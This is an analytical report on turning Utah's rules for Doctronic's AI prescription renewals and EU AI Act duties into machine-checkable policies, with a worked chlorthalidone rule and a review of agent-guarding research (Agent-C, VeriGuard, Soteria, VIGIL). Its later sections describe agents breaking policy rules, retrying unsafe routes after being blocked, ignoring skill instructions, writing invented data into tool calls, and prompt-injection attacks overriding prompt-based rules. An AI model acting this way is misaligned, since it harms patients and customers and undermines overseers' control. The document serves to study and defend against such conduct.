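Utah has since removed butalbital from the formulary without publishing a reason. The Utah Office of AI Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out "controlled or addictive substances", which is broader than controlled substances alone. The page doesn't define "addictive", so its wording didn't settle whether butalbital was excluded.

The formulary's contents also don't match the Office's May memo, which describes it as excluding injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Schedule C includes the hormone medroxyprogesterone without specifying a form, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives its brand names as Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. The memo itself names blood tests relevant to metformin and statins, which are both on the list. These mismatches weaken the Office's argument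 that requiring access to full health records would add little safety because the formulary already left out the drugs for which the records matter most.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin lists pain medicines among the exclusions, though the formulary includes ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac. The firm may have meant opioids. Engineers working from these summaries instead of Schedule C would have built a different system.

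If a drug is put on a permitted list by mistake, the program will approve it. Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed Doctronic's list and had several drugs removed before launch, but nearly all the remaining entries give only a name, without a dose, form or duration. US labelling limits ketorolac tablets to five days' use because of the risk of bleeding and other harms, but the shortest renewal the system offers is 30 days. The check against guidelines should catch a 30-day ketorolac renewal, but the formulary check would not. The Office also wants to bar the system from renewing short courses of prednisone, a steroid, but an entry that gives only the drug's name covers both short courses and long-term treatment.

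A better entry would state the drug, its form, the highest dose, the condition it treats and the longest supply. Schedule C lists one or two conditions for each drug, but the contract bars only unlisted medicines and doesn't address unlisted uses. Verapamil, for example, is listed for high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, but some patients take it to prevent cluster headaches. Legion's entries are more specific in that they name the slow-release forms of bupropion.

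The list also needs one official copy. Schedule C has 192 numbered entries, but Doctronic's public version gives the total as 190 and leaves out lidocaine patches. A patient who uses the patches can't tell from the two lists whether the system may renew them.

### What a closed list costs patients

Doctronic directs patients whose medicine isn't listed to a telehealth visit, which cost $39 at the time of its proposal. That is modest for one prescription, but patients who take several medicines would be more likely to need a visit. If the list covered 90% of prescriptions, and whether it covered one of a patient's medicines had no bearing on the others, a patient with five medicines would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding all of them on it.

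The requirements for an online account and a photographed label exclude patients too. Nau notes that the service may not work for people who lack internet access or aren't comfortable with technology. He also expects most patients to learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, so the pharmacy may still contact their usual doctor.

Excluding drugs from the pilot does the most serious harm to patients for whom a gap in treatment is dangerous. Doctronic's formulary contains no insulin or epilepsy medicines. This prevents the system from renewing them wrongly, but a patient who runs out of an epilepsy drug may have a seizure, and one who runs out of insulin can become dangerously ill within days. The Office defends the pilot partly by citing the harm from missed medicines, so it should count that harm when it decides what to exclude. For these drugs, it could consider a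 short emergency supply with an urgent referral to a doctor.

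## Turning written requirements into rules a computer can check

Someone still has to translate most of Utah's limits on Doctronic's system into exact rules before a program can apply them. The small decisions this involves affect which patients get their medicine, so a programmer who makes them alone and doesn't write them down is unintentionally setting medical policy.

### From the text to the rule

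The translation takes eight steps:

1. Collect the texts that bind the system, and note the status of each. For Doctronic these are the contract, its schedules and the laws that still apply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 memo goes on a separate list, since its proposals bind the company only if the parties add them to the contract.
2. Extract each duty, permission and prohibition, along with its clause and the party that must comply. ISACA's *Executable Compliance*, from a professional association for IT auditors, describes storing each requirement as a structured entry with its risk, the control that satisfies it and the evidence for auditors.
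3. Define every term, including obvious ones such as "refill", "visit" and "on file".
4. Name the data field that answers each predicate, and the source that supplies it. If no such field exists, the rule can't run, however clear its wording.
5. Say what happens when the field is empty. Otherwise the software's default settles it.
6. Choose a form for the rule, such as a check on a single action or a running total.
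7. Test the rule on cases whose correct answers somebody worked out from the source text, without looking at the code.
8. Have the owner of the source text sign off the definitions and the test results.

In practice a team will return to earlier steps. It may define "recent blood test" carefully, then discover at step 4 that the pharmacy's dispensing records contain no blood tests. People can sign off on the rule without reading code. For example, a doctor advising the state could look at 20 invented patients, with the rule's answer beside each, and point out any wrong answers.

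### Rego, Cedar and missing data

A team can write the rules in any programming language, but checks scattered through an application's code are hard to audit. Putting the rules in the agent's own instructions is worse, because the model may ignore them or a malicious message may override them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore recommends a separate layer between the agent and its tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a layer, but the argument applies equally to other products. Rego and Cedar are two widely used languages for writing the rules.

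Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that makes decisions for other software. According to Open Policy Agent's *Introduction*, the other software sends it a query with structured data, then enforces the decision itself. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* traces Rego to Datalog, a decades-old query language. A Rego rule can search the data for anything that violates the policy. It can return a set of items instead of a yes or no, so one rule could return every reason for sending a case to a doctor.

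Cedar, which AWS developed, is narrower. It checks whether a principal (the person or software making the request) may take an action on a resource in a given context. For example, it could check whether the renewal agent may send an order to a particular pharmacy, given the drug and the number of days. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

Missing data causes trouble in both languages. Suppose a drug requires a recent blood panel, and a programmer is choosing between two rules:

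```
A.  permit a renewal when the panel is at most 30 days old
B.  forbid a renewal when the panel is more than 30 days old
    (alongside a general rule that permits listed drugs)
```

A and B are equivalent for patients with a blood panel on file. If there is no panel, Cedar can't calculate its age, so the rule produces an error and Cedar skips it. Under A, nothing then permits the renewal, so Cedar denies it. Under B, Cedar skips the prohibition but the general permission still applies, so the patient gets a renewal without any blood test.

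Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because, if an error blocked the request, one faulty rule added to 100 working ones could shut down a whole application. Cedar reports the errors, but the surrounding software will stop in response only if someone programs it to.

Rego has a similar problem, since a query that matches nothing can return "undefined" rather than false. A deny rule may then fail to apply because data is missing. The date check in Styra's *Rego Built-in Function* avoids this by defaulting to "not allowed" and changing the result only if the date passes the check.

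It is therefore safer to write a requirement as a condition of the permission, as in A. But when Cedar denies a request by default, it has no rule to report as the cause, so a doctor who receives the case won't know why it was denied. The team can add a separate rule that forbids renewals with no panel on file, only to supply the reason. Cedar also returns only "allow" or "deny", so the surrounding software has to determine whether to escalate or refuse each denied request.

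### Four forms of rule

The simplest rules check a single proposed action, for example whether a supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days. In an AWS example, a shop's agent may not refund an order more than 90 days old. Because the answer depends only on the request and the data supplied with it, software can analyse these rules mathematically. AWS's tool can prove that a rule permits nothing, permits everything or conflicts with another. In one example, a rule allows refunds under $100 to gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers, so gold customers never get a refund. These proofs cover only the logic, so they would not catch a rule that is consistent but wrongly accepts a six-year-old blood test.

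The check also depends on accurate data. In AWS's service, the case details that a rule can read are the tool call's inputs, which the agent's model writes. A rule that reads the blood-test date could therefore be checking a date the model made up.

Rules about order or timing depend on what the agent did earlier. Cedar can't express them, so in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that also reads a history of tool calls. With Dogwood, a rule can allow a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Another rule, in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, lets an agent transfer money only to an account that it has already looked up in the same session. A renewal system could catch invented dates in the same way, by requiring the date in the request to match one that a records search has just returned.

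Dogwood is much less useful for medical schedules. AWS's service looks back at most 24 hours, and only within one session, so it can't count 30 or 90 days between renewals. A rule about those periods has to read stored dates from the patient's record, which makes it a check on one action again. Dogwood's history conditions also prevent the use of Cedar's mathematical analysis, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). They can't yet require that something eventually happens, although AWS plans to add this. A rule can withhold the next renewal until the patient sees a doctor, but if she never asks for another renewal, the rule never runs and nobody follows up.

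A cumulative limit caps a count or a total over several actions, so it can catch harm that builds up from individually acceptable steps. Utah's "limited number" of renewals before a clinician's visit becomes such a limit once someone supplies the number. The limit's effect also depends on what it counts. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up requests, it blocks the third, but if it adds up completed transfers, all three go through because the total is still zero when each request arrives. In AWS's service, the total also restarts with each new session, and the caller decides when a session starts. A yearly limit on a patient's renewals therefore needs a counter in the patient's record.

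In the last form, a language model judges something by following a written instruction. For example, the instruction might be "score from 0 to 1 how strongly this conversation suggests suicidal thoughts, including indirect hints", and the rule might escalate any conversation that scores above 0.2. This is the only form that can capture hints. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced a similar feature, which lets a policy use the results of automated content checks. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how the check returns a score from 0 to 1 and the policy compares it with a threshold.

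A computer can compare the score with 0.2 exactly, but the score itself is a model's judgement and can be wrong. Two patients can express the same thought in different words and get different scores, and nobody can prove in advance that the model will catch a particular hint. The 0.2 is also a risk threshold and needs evidence behind it. It makes sense to use such scores to add escalations on top of the exact checks, so that a mistaken score can't switch off the other limits.

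### Working through the chlorthalidone rule

Chlorthalidone lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys remove more salt and water. It can also reduce the electrolytes potassium and sodium in the blood to dangerous levels. A basic metabolic panel measures both, along with kidney function. The Office's memo proposes that each patient have a basic metabolic panel "on file within 30 days of the first refill". It would also require a physician visit "at day 90" to check her electrolytes and blood pressure again.

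A programmer has to settle at least six questions before turning this into a rule.

"First refill" could mean the patient's first ever or her first through Doctronic. If she has taken the drug for six years, a panel from six years ago would satisfy the first meaning, but it would show almost nothing about her kidneys today. The second meaning fits the requirement's purpose much better because it calls for a new panel.

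The panel could come before or after that refill. The "after" reading has some basis, since doctors often check electrolytes a few weeks after a patient starts a diuretic, but a patient asking for a renewal has already started. If the panel may follow the refill, the system should also limit the first supply to 30 days, because otherwise a patient who skips the test still has two months of tablets. The memo's proposal for blood thinners avoids the problem by requiring current laboratory values before the drug is released and starting with a 30-day supply, but the chlorthalidone sentence includes neither safeguard.

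The memo doesn't specify which laboratories or panels count. A comprehensive metabolic panel includes everything in the basic one, but a program that searches only for "basic metabolic panel" will reject it. Each sample also has several dates. The medically relevant one is the date of the blood draw, which may be days before the result reaches the file.

The literal wording also allows any result. A panel showing dangerously low potassium is still "on file", so the system could renew the drug that is causing the problem. Hardly anyone would want this, but a program will do it unless the rule covers abnormal results.

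"Day 90" needs a starting point, and probably some flexibility, because few patients will see a doctor on exactly that day. The blood-thinner proposal specifies "approximately day 90". A rule that checks only the date of the request would also let a patient on day 85 get another 90 days of tablets and reach day 175 without a visit, so it is better to check when the new supply will run out.

Finally, the programmer needs to know whether a video call counts as a physician visit. If it does, the patient still needs a blood test and a blood-pressure reading from somewhere else.

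One reasonable set of answers gives this rule:

```
RULE     Chlorthalidone renewal
SOURCE   Policy Memorandum, 6 May 2026, section 7 (proposal)

start    = date of the patient's first chlorthalidone renewal
           through Doctronic, or today if this is the first
panel    = latest basic or comprehensive metabolic panel from a
           certified laboratory, dated by when the blood was drawn
visit    = a completed physician visit, in person or by video, at
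           least 60 days after start, with electrolytes and
           blood pressure recorded
covered  = today + number of days requested

IF there is no panel, or the panel has no date
     -> ESCALATE: no usable panel
IF the panel is from more than 30 days before start
     -> ESCALATE: panel too old
IF sodium, potassium or creatinine is missing from the panel,
   or outside the laboratory's normal range
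     -> ESCALATE: doctor to review results
IF covered is more than 90 days after start, and there is no visit
     -> ESCALATE: visit due
OTHERWISE
     -> go on to the other rules
```

Creatinine is the panel's main measure of kidney function. The last line doesn't approve the renewal, because the formulary, identity and symptom checks still apply. The 60-day minimum is an invented figure that keeps a visit in the first week from counting as the day-90 check.

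The most useful test cases are those where two plausible readings give different answers:

| Case | This rule | Reading that gives the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| First Doctronic renewal, normal panel from 12 days ago | Continue | None |
| The same, but the panel is comprehensive | Continue | Only a basic panel counts |
| First Doctronic renewal, only panel dates from her first refill six years ago | Escalate | "First refill" means first ever |
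| First Doctronic renewal, no panel, blood test booked for next week | Escalate | The panel may come afterwards |
| First Doctronic renewal, recent panel with potassium of 2.9 (normal is about 3.5 to 5) | Escalate | Any result counts |
| Day 85, asks for 90 more days, no visit | Escalate | The visit matters only from day 90 |

The Office and its clinical advisers could go through this table in a few minutes. They should also confirm that they want only one panel and one visit. Their proposals require a physician's review twice a year for blood thinners and every quarter for long-term prednisone, but nothing after day 90 for chlorthalidone. That may be an oversight, but the programmer should ask about it rather than add a requirement.

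Surescripts records don't reliably include laboratory results, so the panel would normally have to come from the patient's health record. But the same memo recommends letting patients decline both to share that record and to take the free telehealth appointment offered as an alternative. For a patient who declines both, the system will usually find the panel field empty and escalate the chlorthalidone request. Escalating is probably right medically, but in practice it takes the drug off the automated service for many people without a regular doctor, who are among those the Office most wants to help. Letting patients upload a laboratory report would help some of them, though the system would then need a way to verify it.

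### Forty-three criteria from the EU AI Act

Legislation also has to be turned into checkable rules, but it tends to be vaguer than a sentence about one drug. Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act set duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, translates these articles into 43 yes-or-no criteria, with the rules written in the policy language Rego. Some rules run before a system goes live and others while it operates.

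| Group | Criteria | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | The model's supplier has published a summary of its training data |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Advice doesn't change with the customer's implied age or income |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | The system resists enough simulated attacks |
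| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | New reference documents trigger a reassessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Each check records the article it serves |

Step 2, identifying who owes each duty, is easy to get wrong. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an earlier version of their work misread the duty to document training data. A company that builds on someone else's model can rely on the supplier's summary of that model's training data, and has to document only what it controls, such as the examples it used to fine-tune the model. A program that enforced the earlier reading would have failed these companies for lacking records of the supplier's training data.

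The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so Paul and Nandy calculate one:

required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider considers acceptable. The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. If a provider claimed 95% and tolerates a drop of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the system must pass at least 92% of the tests. If the provider claimed only 91%, the result would be 88%, so the 90% floor applies instead. The software records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can challenge any of them.

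Recording the sources is the best idea in the framework, and Utah could do the same for every "30 days" and "day 90" in its memo. The formula is weaker because a provider chooses its own tolerance and makes its own claim about the baseline, so it can get an easier test by making a modest claim. Only the floor prevents this, and there are no official standards for the floor yet.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two working systems and compared it with an audit by lawyers and engineers. One was an advisory chatbot in the Act's creditworthiness category that answered 12,000 questions a day, and the other wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. The framework reproduced all 12 of the auditors' findings, including three violations that could bring penalties. Eight of the findings were for the chatbot and four were for the marketing system. Checking the chatbot with the framework took 18 hours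 of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged.

The chatbot's operators rebuilt its library of reference documents three times in six weeks, and its rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model itself hadn't changed, so it wasn't clear that the law required a new assessment. The framework's continuous check, which compares a digital fingerprint of the library with the one from the last assessment, caught the first rebuild. But the fingerprint also changes when someone corrects a typo, so this check will produce some needless reassessments.

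Another finding also depends on an unstated choice. Staff had reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, which under the framework counted as far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. If the phrase means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough and the staff were only slightly short. If it means measuring the error rate to within 5 percentage points, they need about 380. Both readings use the same declared numbers, so the record needs to show the calculation as well as each number and its source.

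The bias check has a similar weakness. It varies a customer's implied characteristics, measures eight features of the replies, such as how cautious they are, and passes the system if no feature differs significantly. With 500 test questions, three of the chatbot's eight features differed significantly. Small samples rarely produce significant differences, so the rule should set a minimum number of questions to prevent a company from passing more easily by asking fewer.

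The results are encouraging, but they cover only two systems, and the 18 hours don't appear to include the time spent writing the criteria. The software also doesn't cover every duty. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* points out that deciding whether a system counts as high-risk requires human judgement about its purpose and setting. The 43 criteria depend on someone having already made that decision.

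The final sign-off is harder to get for a law than for Utah's memo, because a company can't ask the European Parliament to approve its definition of "appropriate" the way Doctronic's engineers can ask the Office what it meant by "first refill". Paul and Nandy accept that their criteria reflect their own reading, which regulators, courts and official standards may eventually correct. Companies will wait longer for that guidance than Paul and Nandy assumed, because a later amendment postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, the date given in their paper, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

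## How reliably rules are translated and enforced

Audits against formal rules measure conformance, the share of runs in which an agent breaks none of the rules. High conformance shows that the software enforces the rules, but not that the rules capture the requirement. For example, if a chlorthalidone rule accepted any blood panel, whatever the result, a program could apply it flawlessly and still endanger patients. Checking the rules themselves requires comparing the system's decisions with answers that people reached without using the rules. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide much better evidence about enforcement than about whether the rules were right.

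### Translating prose with a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several teams have tried using language models instead. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tested this on documents including Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act and the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. For each rule it finds, a model fills in a form covering who must comply, under what conditions, with what exceptions and with what evidence. Further model calls look for mistakes and repair them. For comparison, two people did the same work independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

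The model was good at finding the passages that contain rules. Its F1 score, which reflects both how many of the real passages it found and how many of its findings were correct, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 across four documents. It was much worse at filling in the forms, where the average similarity to the human versions was 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes the rules as closely matching human work, which is fair only for where the rules are located.

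The low scores probably overstate the problem. Another language model did most of the similarity scoring, and two correct versions of a rule can use different words. The human annotators also agreed less about whom a rule applied to than about whether a passage contained one. Still, the danger is in getting a rule's details wrong. In a separate comparison, the stronger of two models scored 0.93 on exceptions but only 0.43 on conditions. The exceptions score may be too high, since most clauses probably have none and two blank fields would count as a match.

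Some translation errors are more dangerous than others. Datla and colleagues found recurring trouble with dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, and conditions that appeared outside the passage the model was reading. A lost condition or missed exception makes a rule too broad, so a prohibition will block safe cases and a permission will allow unsafe ones, as when "renew if the potassium is normal" becomes "renew".

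The model also blurred the differences between "may", "should" and "shall", which can create duties that were not in the original text. For example, Utah's memo recommends letting patients decline to share their health records. A translation that made sharing compulsory would exclude patients who declined.

Patients are likely to complain about wrongful refusals and invented duties, so somebody will probably notice them, but a wrongful renewal looks like any other renewal. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the conditions and exceptions attached to permissions.

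Machine translation is a cheap way to get a first draft. Translating the four documents cost about $20 in total and took at most three hours per document, while an experienced person would need four to seven hours for the 51 rules from the AI Act alone. But only a third of those 51 rules had a clear pass or fail, compared with 86% of the 77 rules from HIPAA. The AI Act is vaguer than HIPAA, so a better translator wouldn't fix this.

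Datla and colleagues also turned three HIPAA rules into checks on an assistant's replies. Over 60 prompts, the share of replies that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%. Nearly all the improvement came on prompts that disguised or combined requests, since the assistant rarely broke a rule on plainly worded prompts. However, a language model graded each reply against the same formal rules, so a rule that misstated HIPAA could have scored just as well.

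### Policy as prompt and VeriGuard

Another approach, known as policy as prompt, gives a language model the policy as written instructions instead of formal rules, and the model judges each request or action. Some versions first arrange the policy as a tree whose entries link back to the source text, which helps an auditor trace a decision. As with other model judgements, similar cases may get different answers. Datla and colleagues add that someone still has to write the prompts carefully enough to reflect the policy's clauses.

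*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) kept the formal rules and added a mathematical proof. The system asks the user about ambiguities in a request, then has a language model write a policy in Python code and a list of constraints that the policy must satisfy. One constraint might be that the policy never allows a request for data outside the user's role. The system tests the code, and then a separate program tries to prove that it satisfies every constraint for all possible inputs.

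The weakness is that a language model writes both the code and the constraints. If it misunderstands the request in the same way both times, the proof will succeed even though the rule is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user confirming that the constraints match the intent. A language model also extracts the facts that the policy checks, so correct code may still receive a wrong fact.

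On a benchmark about access to intensive-care databases, VeriGuard decided every case correctly with each of three models, while hand-coded rules from an earlier study got 81% right. The benchmark supplied the correct answers, so this is evidence that the generated rules captured the requirement. But the requirement was a clear list of which roles may see which data, which is much easier to translate than a term like "clinical complexity". On a benchmark of restricted web tasks, accuracy was 95% to 97%, and most errors were actions blocked needlessly.

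A third benchmark tested resistance to attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52% of attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and VeriGuard stopped them all. A simpler guard, in which a model judged whether each action complied with the policy, much as in policy as prompt, also stopped every attack. But the agent completed 40% of its legitimate tasks under that guard, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. Attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the formal proof, so this benchmark couldn't show whether the proof made the agent any safer.

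### How Agent-C checks the order of actions

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about order, such as querying a patient's dispensing records before sending a renewal. It works in four steps:

1. It records every tool call, its result and relevant facts from the database.
2. When the model proposes a new call, the software adds that call to the record and converts the record and the rules into logical formulas.
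3. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy formulas, determines whether any continuation could still comply with the rules.
4. If none could, the software rejects the call and the model produces another.

A rule can also require that one action follow another. Agent-C can't block anything immediately under such a rule, because the required action might still come, but the agent can't finish normally until it does. "Before" and "after" refer to positions in the record, so a 30-day limit would need an extra function to look up the dates.

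Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. They compared it with DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy and judges each action, and AgentSpec, which applies formal rules when the agent proposes an action. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the results on the 115 retail tasks were:

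| Guard | Conformance | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

Conformance was 100% with all five models in the study. The gains in completed tasks were less consistent. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed 39% of the airline tasks and Agent-C completed 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, improved only from 77% to 80% on the retail tasks, but when the simulated customers wanted something forbidden, the share of its cases ending in harm fell from 29% to zero.

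The 100% figure mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because the researchers turned the policy into formal rules themselves and Agent-C's design guarantees that it blocks any call that breaks those rules. An agent that refused every request could also score 100%. Task completion is a better measure of usefulness, and even with Agent-C, the two commercial models completed only about 43% of the airline tasks.

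Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. The generated rules included some redundant checks, but a small Qwen model completed 42% of tasks with either the generated or the hand-written rules. This is encouraging, but a single benchmark can easily miss a difference that matters only in unusual cases.

### Soteria's plans and VIGIL's histories

Agent-C makes sure that a compliant continuation exists, but not that it will finish the customer's task. Suppose an agent may replace old prescriptions with new ones. If the rules allow it to cancel the old prescription but then forbid it from issuing the new one, it could leave the patient without a prescription while complying at every step.

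*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by checking a plan before the agent acts. The model writes a plan with branches for different circumstances, using ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as a cancellation. A verifier then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. If the plan fails any check, the model gets an explanation and up to eight retries.

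A separate monitor checks each tool call as the agent works and blocks violations. This matters because the agent can depart from its plan, and Soteria will proceed with a partly verified plan if retries run out. After a block, the agent can refer to the plan for alternatives.

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models. Soteria reached 100% conformance throughout, while no competing method exceeded 93%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90% of the retail tasks, compared with 47%. On longer computer tasks, it completed only 19%, compared with 12% for the best alternative. Planning more than doubled the cost per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6, to about 80 cents.

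The monitor produced most of the gain in conformance. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan gave 74% conformance. Verification and sub-plans raised it to 80%, and the monitor raised it to 100%. The monitor also increased the share of tasks completed within the rules from 50% to 60%.

VIGIL, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), aims to reduce the work of writing rules for each new application. It works with "skills", packages of instructions and software that extend what an agent can do. A language model drafts formal rules from a skill's documentation, using only actions and values that appear in the agent's record, and a solver then checks the whole history against them. VIGIL recognizes the same action when different commands perform it, and it can track a particular item from step to step. In a clinic, it could detect that an agent had looked up one patient's blood panel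 and then renewed another patient's prescription.

The main test used 152 hand-labelled runs. VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 violations and wrongly flagged 12 harmless runs. A language model that read the whole history wrongly flagged only 5 harmless runs but missed a third of the violations. This suggests that policy as prompt works better as an additional check than as the only one.

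In one of VIGIL's mistakes, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated rule left out the word "bulk" and blocked a harmless change to a single event. The solver applied the mistranslated rule correctly. Some of the violations VIGIL missed involved steps that never appeared in the record of tool calls, so no rule about that record could have caught them.

### What blocking costs in completed tasks

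In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and drew attention to what they call the verifier tax. In one experiment on τ-bench, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often kept trying other unsafe routes instead of finding a permitted one or stopping.

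This result comes from a single study of two fairly small open models. Nobody has replicated the figures, and the survey rates the certainty as "Very Low". Agent-C and Soteria raised the number of completed tasks on similar benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that they help the agent find a permitted alternative instead of only refusing and leaving it to guess.

VeriGuard's comparison of responses to a violation supports this explanation:

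| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 45% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 12% | 62% |
| Explain, and also stop the tool call | 0% | 63% |

An explanation alone didn't stop the agent from continuing with the unsafe action, and blocking alone greatly reduced the useful work it completed. Combining them avoided both problems, so a renewal system that blocks an order should also tell the agent why.

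Blocking can even raise task success without elaborate planning. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short programs that check a proposed change against an airline's database before allowing it. With GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, success on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a second experiment with three times as many runs. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61% to 72%, but the researchers haven't replicated that result.

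The checks helped because the airline's tools carried out any properly formatted request, even if the policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Blocking a forbidden cancellation gave the agent a chance to recover before it ruined the task. The shop's tools already rejected many forbidden requests, and extra checks brought no improvement. A hospital would benefit most from such checks where its records software accepts changes that hospital policy forbids.

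Guarantees about the next action are also much stronger than guarantees about the whole task. Dantas and colleagues conclude that monitors protect only one step or a short stretch ahead, because they can't check actions that the agent hasn't yet proposed. AgentSpec and Agent-C both have this limit. VIGIL examines the entire past, but it can't determine until the end of a run whether the agent met its remaining obligations. Soteria's proof covers every path in a fully verified plan, but once the agent leaves the plan, only the monitor's protection remains.

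Designers can get longer guarantees by fixing the workflow in advance. The survey describes a tool that checks such workflows in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it checked failed a rule about human approval. Prescription renewal may suit this approach, since the steps rarely change. Designers can't get the same guarantees for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along.

### Whether the rules were right

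The studies differ in what they used as the correct answer, and that determines whether they could detect a bad rule.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Could it reveal a bad rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Datla and colleagues, extraction | Rules that people extracted | Yes |
| Datla and colleagues, HIPAA assistant | The extracted rules themselves | No |
| VeriGuard, data and web access | The benchmarks' own answers | Yes |
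| Agent-C, conformance | The researchers' reading of the policy | No |
| Soteria, conformance | The researchers' formal rules | No |
| VIGIL, labelled runs | People's judgement of each run | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, audit of blocks | The correct solution to each task | Yes |

Reddy and colleagues audited each block by comparing it with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42, so it usually stopped the agent from doing what the customer was entitled to. Both checks would have received a perfect score on a conformance test, because the software enforced each one exactly as written. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so even the cancellation check might do worse on new ones.

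Task success gives some indirect evidence about the rules in Agent-C and Soteria. If a rule is too strict, the agent will fail tasks it should complete. A rule that is too lenient is harder to detect, because it causes a failure only when a task leads the agent to do something the rule should have forbidden.

He and colleagues checked Soteria's rules against the policy clause by clause, spending a few hours on each benchmark. They later found errors and omissions while auditing the results, so the perfect conformance score applies to the rules as corrected after that audit. Most organizations should expect to make similar corrections, and a few hours of checking is a small effort compared with the harm a wrong medical rule could cause.

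Passing a syntax check also proves little about whether formal rules have the right meaning. The survey cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote properly formed planning problems 96% of the time, but only 25% had the right meaning. Newer models are probably much better at this.

A faithful translation can also carry over gaps in the original text. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from companies and public catalogues, and confirmed 34 violations. Some occurred because agents ignored clear instructions, others because the instructions had gaps. NVIDIA's skills, for example, set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs to expensive computers, and the company acknowledged the problem. Similarly, Doctronic's agreement lacks Legion's hard stop for mania, so even a perfect translation of it would lack one too.

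## Cases that the rules do not settle

Even carefully written rules will not settle every request. A rule may contain a vague term or depend on missing data, two rules may conflict, or something may happen that nobody anticipated. A doctor in that position uses judgement, often without noticing that the instructions don't cover the case, but software follows its default, so someone has to choose that default in advance.

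### What counts as "routine" monitoring

In a memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Doctronic's formulary as excluding "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", but the memo also proposes laboratory requirements for four drugs on the formulary: chlorthalidone and three drugs that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel).

Whether the Office has contradicted itself depends on the word "routine". Warfarin, an older blood thinner, clearly needs routine monitoring because doctors set its dose from frequent blood tests. They don't adjust apixaban that way, but they do check the patient's kidneys occasionally. The memo is consistent if "routine" covers only tests that set the dose, but if it covers any regular blood test, the drugs should never have been on the list.

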